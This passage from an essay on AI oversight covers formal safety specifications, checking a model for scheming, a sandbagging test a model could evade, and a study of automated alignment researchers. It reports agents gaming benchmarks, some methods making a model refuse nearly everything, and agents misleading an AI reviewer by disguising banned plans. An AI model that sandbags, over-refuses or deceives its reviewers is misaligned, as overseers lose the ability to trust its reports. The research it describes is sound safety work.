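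For more general systems, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the world model and the specification are the hard parts. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

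The same difficulty appears in their other examples. For a system that translates programs into another programming language, they specify that the new version must be equivalent to the original and lack certain security flaws. For a medical system, they specify that it must diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which only restates the goal.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

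A model can also allow for a range of behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do. It might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that a car is safe whatever the pedestrian does within that limit. The guarantee would not cover a pedestrian who runs faster.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. But the model inside such a system may be unreadable, and an overseer needs one that people can audit. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit. People can then dispute a particular assumption, though they may not be able to settle the dispute.

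Their safety specifications must also have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy them completely and gain nothing by searching further. This reduces optimisation pressure, but if a specification is missing a requirement, the first result that satisfies it may already be harmful.

### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

An overseer who cannot specify a whole task may be able to divide it until each part has a specification they can judge. However, a part can be harder to specify than the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car, for instance as the absence of collisions, but nobody can formally define what it means for the car's cameras to recognise every object correctly.

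Even when every part has a good specification, the parts may not fit together. In the example with seconds and milliseconds, each part of the program passes its own tests, but the interface has no specification. A contract fixes that problem because programmers know that interfaces exist and can list them.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. An overseer wants to know whether a new AI model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. An AI system writes ten research papers, each with evidence that the new model is not scheming. The overseer checks each paper separately and finds its experiment sound and its conclusion suitably cautious.

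Suppose the overseer initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results provide no evidence about scheming. Overall, the probability of scheming is about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, roughly fifty times higher than if the papers were independent.

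Adding an eleventh part, "check for shared assumptions", helps only if the overseer can recognise the assumptions and judge how much each one matters. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods do not yet solve this problem, because these methods assume that the answers to the parts combine straightforwardly. They still think dividing a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

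### When the stronger system drafts the specification

An overseer may have a question without knowing how to turn it into a test. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* describes a planned AI assistant that would translate such questions into short Python programs. For example, the overseer might ask when a model sandbags (deliberately performs worse on tests).

The program in this example generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives the model each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. The program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points higher without the label. The assistant looks for kinds of task that produce this result, and a person can confirm its findings by running the program.

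Running the program again with new tasks helps rule out false alarms. Suppose the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 3 points from task to task. A model that never sandbags would exceed the threshold by chance about 1.3% of the time, so a search through 1,000 kinds of task would produce about 13 false alarms. Most of them would disappear in the second run.

But running the program a second time does not show whether it is a good test for sandbagging. A model that recognises tests by subtler signs may perform equally badly with and without the label, and the program would then miss the sandbagging. The overseer has to think of this possibility before approving the program. Transluce limits its claim to questions that people can define well, and the assistant is still a plan.

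Approving a specification is also an oversight task, because the overseer has to decide whether the draft expresses what they want, and could be wrong. They could ask another AI system to check the draft, but someone would have to tell that system what makes a specification good, and someone would have to approve those instructions. This chain of checks ends only when a person can judge something directly.

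The simplest way to end the regress of checks is to keep the draft specification short enough to read and understand in full. Even a short draft can be hard to check, though, since one line of Lean may depend on many pages of definitions. The number of drafts also matters. In the October 2026 software proposal, an AI agent drafts updates to the project's decisions and contracts, and a person approves each update separately. The author warns that an approval step that approves everything is only a formality, and recommends recording which updates reviewers reject.

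An overseer who cannot judge the text of a draft specification may still be able to judge its consequences. For example, a person who cannot write a sorting program can check how a contract for one treats a short list. If a draft's verdicts are wrong in 10% of cases, checking 20 random cases has an 88% chance of exposing the fault. At 1%, the chance falls to 18%, and a stronger system that optimises against the draft may then find the faulty cases that the overseer missed.

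Comparing independent drafts of a specification can show the overseer which cases need its judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate examples on which two candidate specifications disagree, so the overseer would only have to say which one is right in each case. As with TiCoder's candidate programs, this comparison won't reveal a mistake that both drafts share.

None of these methods works if the overseer lacks the concepts that the draft uses. Suppose a hospital governor in 1850 received a modern X-ray machine and a draft rule limiting each patient's dose to one millisievert. The rule is short, but the governor would not know what radiation is. Testing the rule's consequences would take decades, because the resulting cancers can take that long to appear. If a second draft set the limit at 100 millisieverts, the governor could see that the two drafts disagree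 but could not tell which is safer. The governor could study physics, but the only available teacher might be whoever wrote the rule.

Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar as AI agents take over more of the work of assessing new models. The assessments may at first resemble those that people write, then increasingly rely on unfamiliar concepts and structures. A human expert can end the regress for a novice, but no such expert exists for concepts that no person understands.

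### Automated researchers and the measures people chose for them

Alignment research is a good test case because developers hope to delegate it to AI systems that may become better at it than they are. Wen and colleagues had already asked AI agents to improve how weak models train strong ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published a broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

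The researchers chose ten known failures to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they selected three to five sets of test items, mostly from public benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 test items and 25 model responses to confirm that it measured the intended behaviour. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small model and receiving a score for each attempt.

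On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

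The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but could not see the test items. For each failure, the researchers also kept another benchmark completely hidden, in files that only the scoring program could read, to test the same kind of failure in a new setting. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further, so those scores were no longer an independent check on the chosen methods. For an independent check, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations designed to provoke misbehaviour in another. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced both the conversations and the verdicts, so this check still depends on one model's judgement.

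The choice of measures made a large difference. When a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it did worse than no training. Some methods for resisting harmful requests made the model refuse nearly everything, and the researchers needed a separate test to reject those methods.

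Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but this test was less strict. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the methods still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance. They say the test rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not run experiments or revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents closed 85%, but according to Anthropic the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

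The agents' figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure. The comparison therefore cannot separate the quality of the agents' ideas from the advantage of repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues take the comparison as support for having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

They also tried a setup closer to oversight by a weaker system. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on an index of general capability, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This trial used Petri as both the target and the test, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to other measures.

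A separate monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study as cheating. In eight of these, agents had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals, for instance by disguising a banned plan. Reviewers therefore cannot assume that drafts from such agents describe the plan honestly.

### Research that no measure captures

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are concerned with a different part of alignment research, in which a developer eventually has to estimate whether a new model is safe to release. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the new one.

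They have no benchmark to check whether that judgement is right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that automated research could therefore produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if no agent intends to deceive. When developers train agents on human approval, the mistakes that survive tend to be those reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

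In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but abandoned the idea when later evidence contradicted it. An over-optimistic assessment of an AI model is more dangerous, because the developer may release the model before anyone discovers the mistake. The risk grows if agents also design the measures, since a flaw in one measure affects all the research that optimises against it.

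Bowkis and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how often errors would go undetected. People also make mistakes in alignment research, and nobody has shown that reviewers would miss more mistakes in work by AI agents than in work by people. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with experiments like sandwiching, and with research projects completed after a model's training cutoff.

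Chen and colleagues respond by accepting that their results may not extend to open-ended research, so the two papers are compatible. They consider their own tasks comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen beforehand determine whether a method works. But people still had to decide that these benchmarks represented the failures that matter, and the agents' success does not show that this decision was right.

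Some failures have no benchmark because they are too rare or too new. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict failures that nobody has seen yet, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. An overseer could check such an evaluation against further examples of the failure, but there would be no examples of a failure that has only been predicted.
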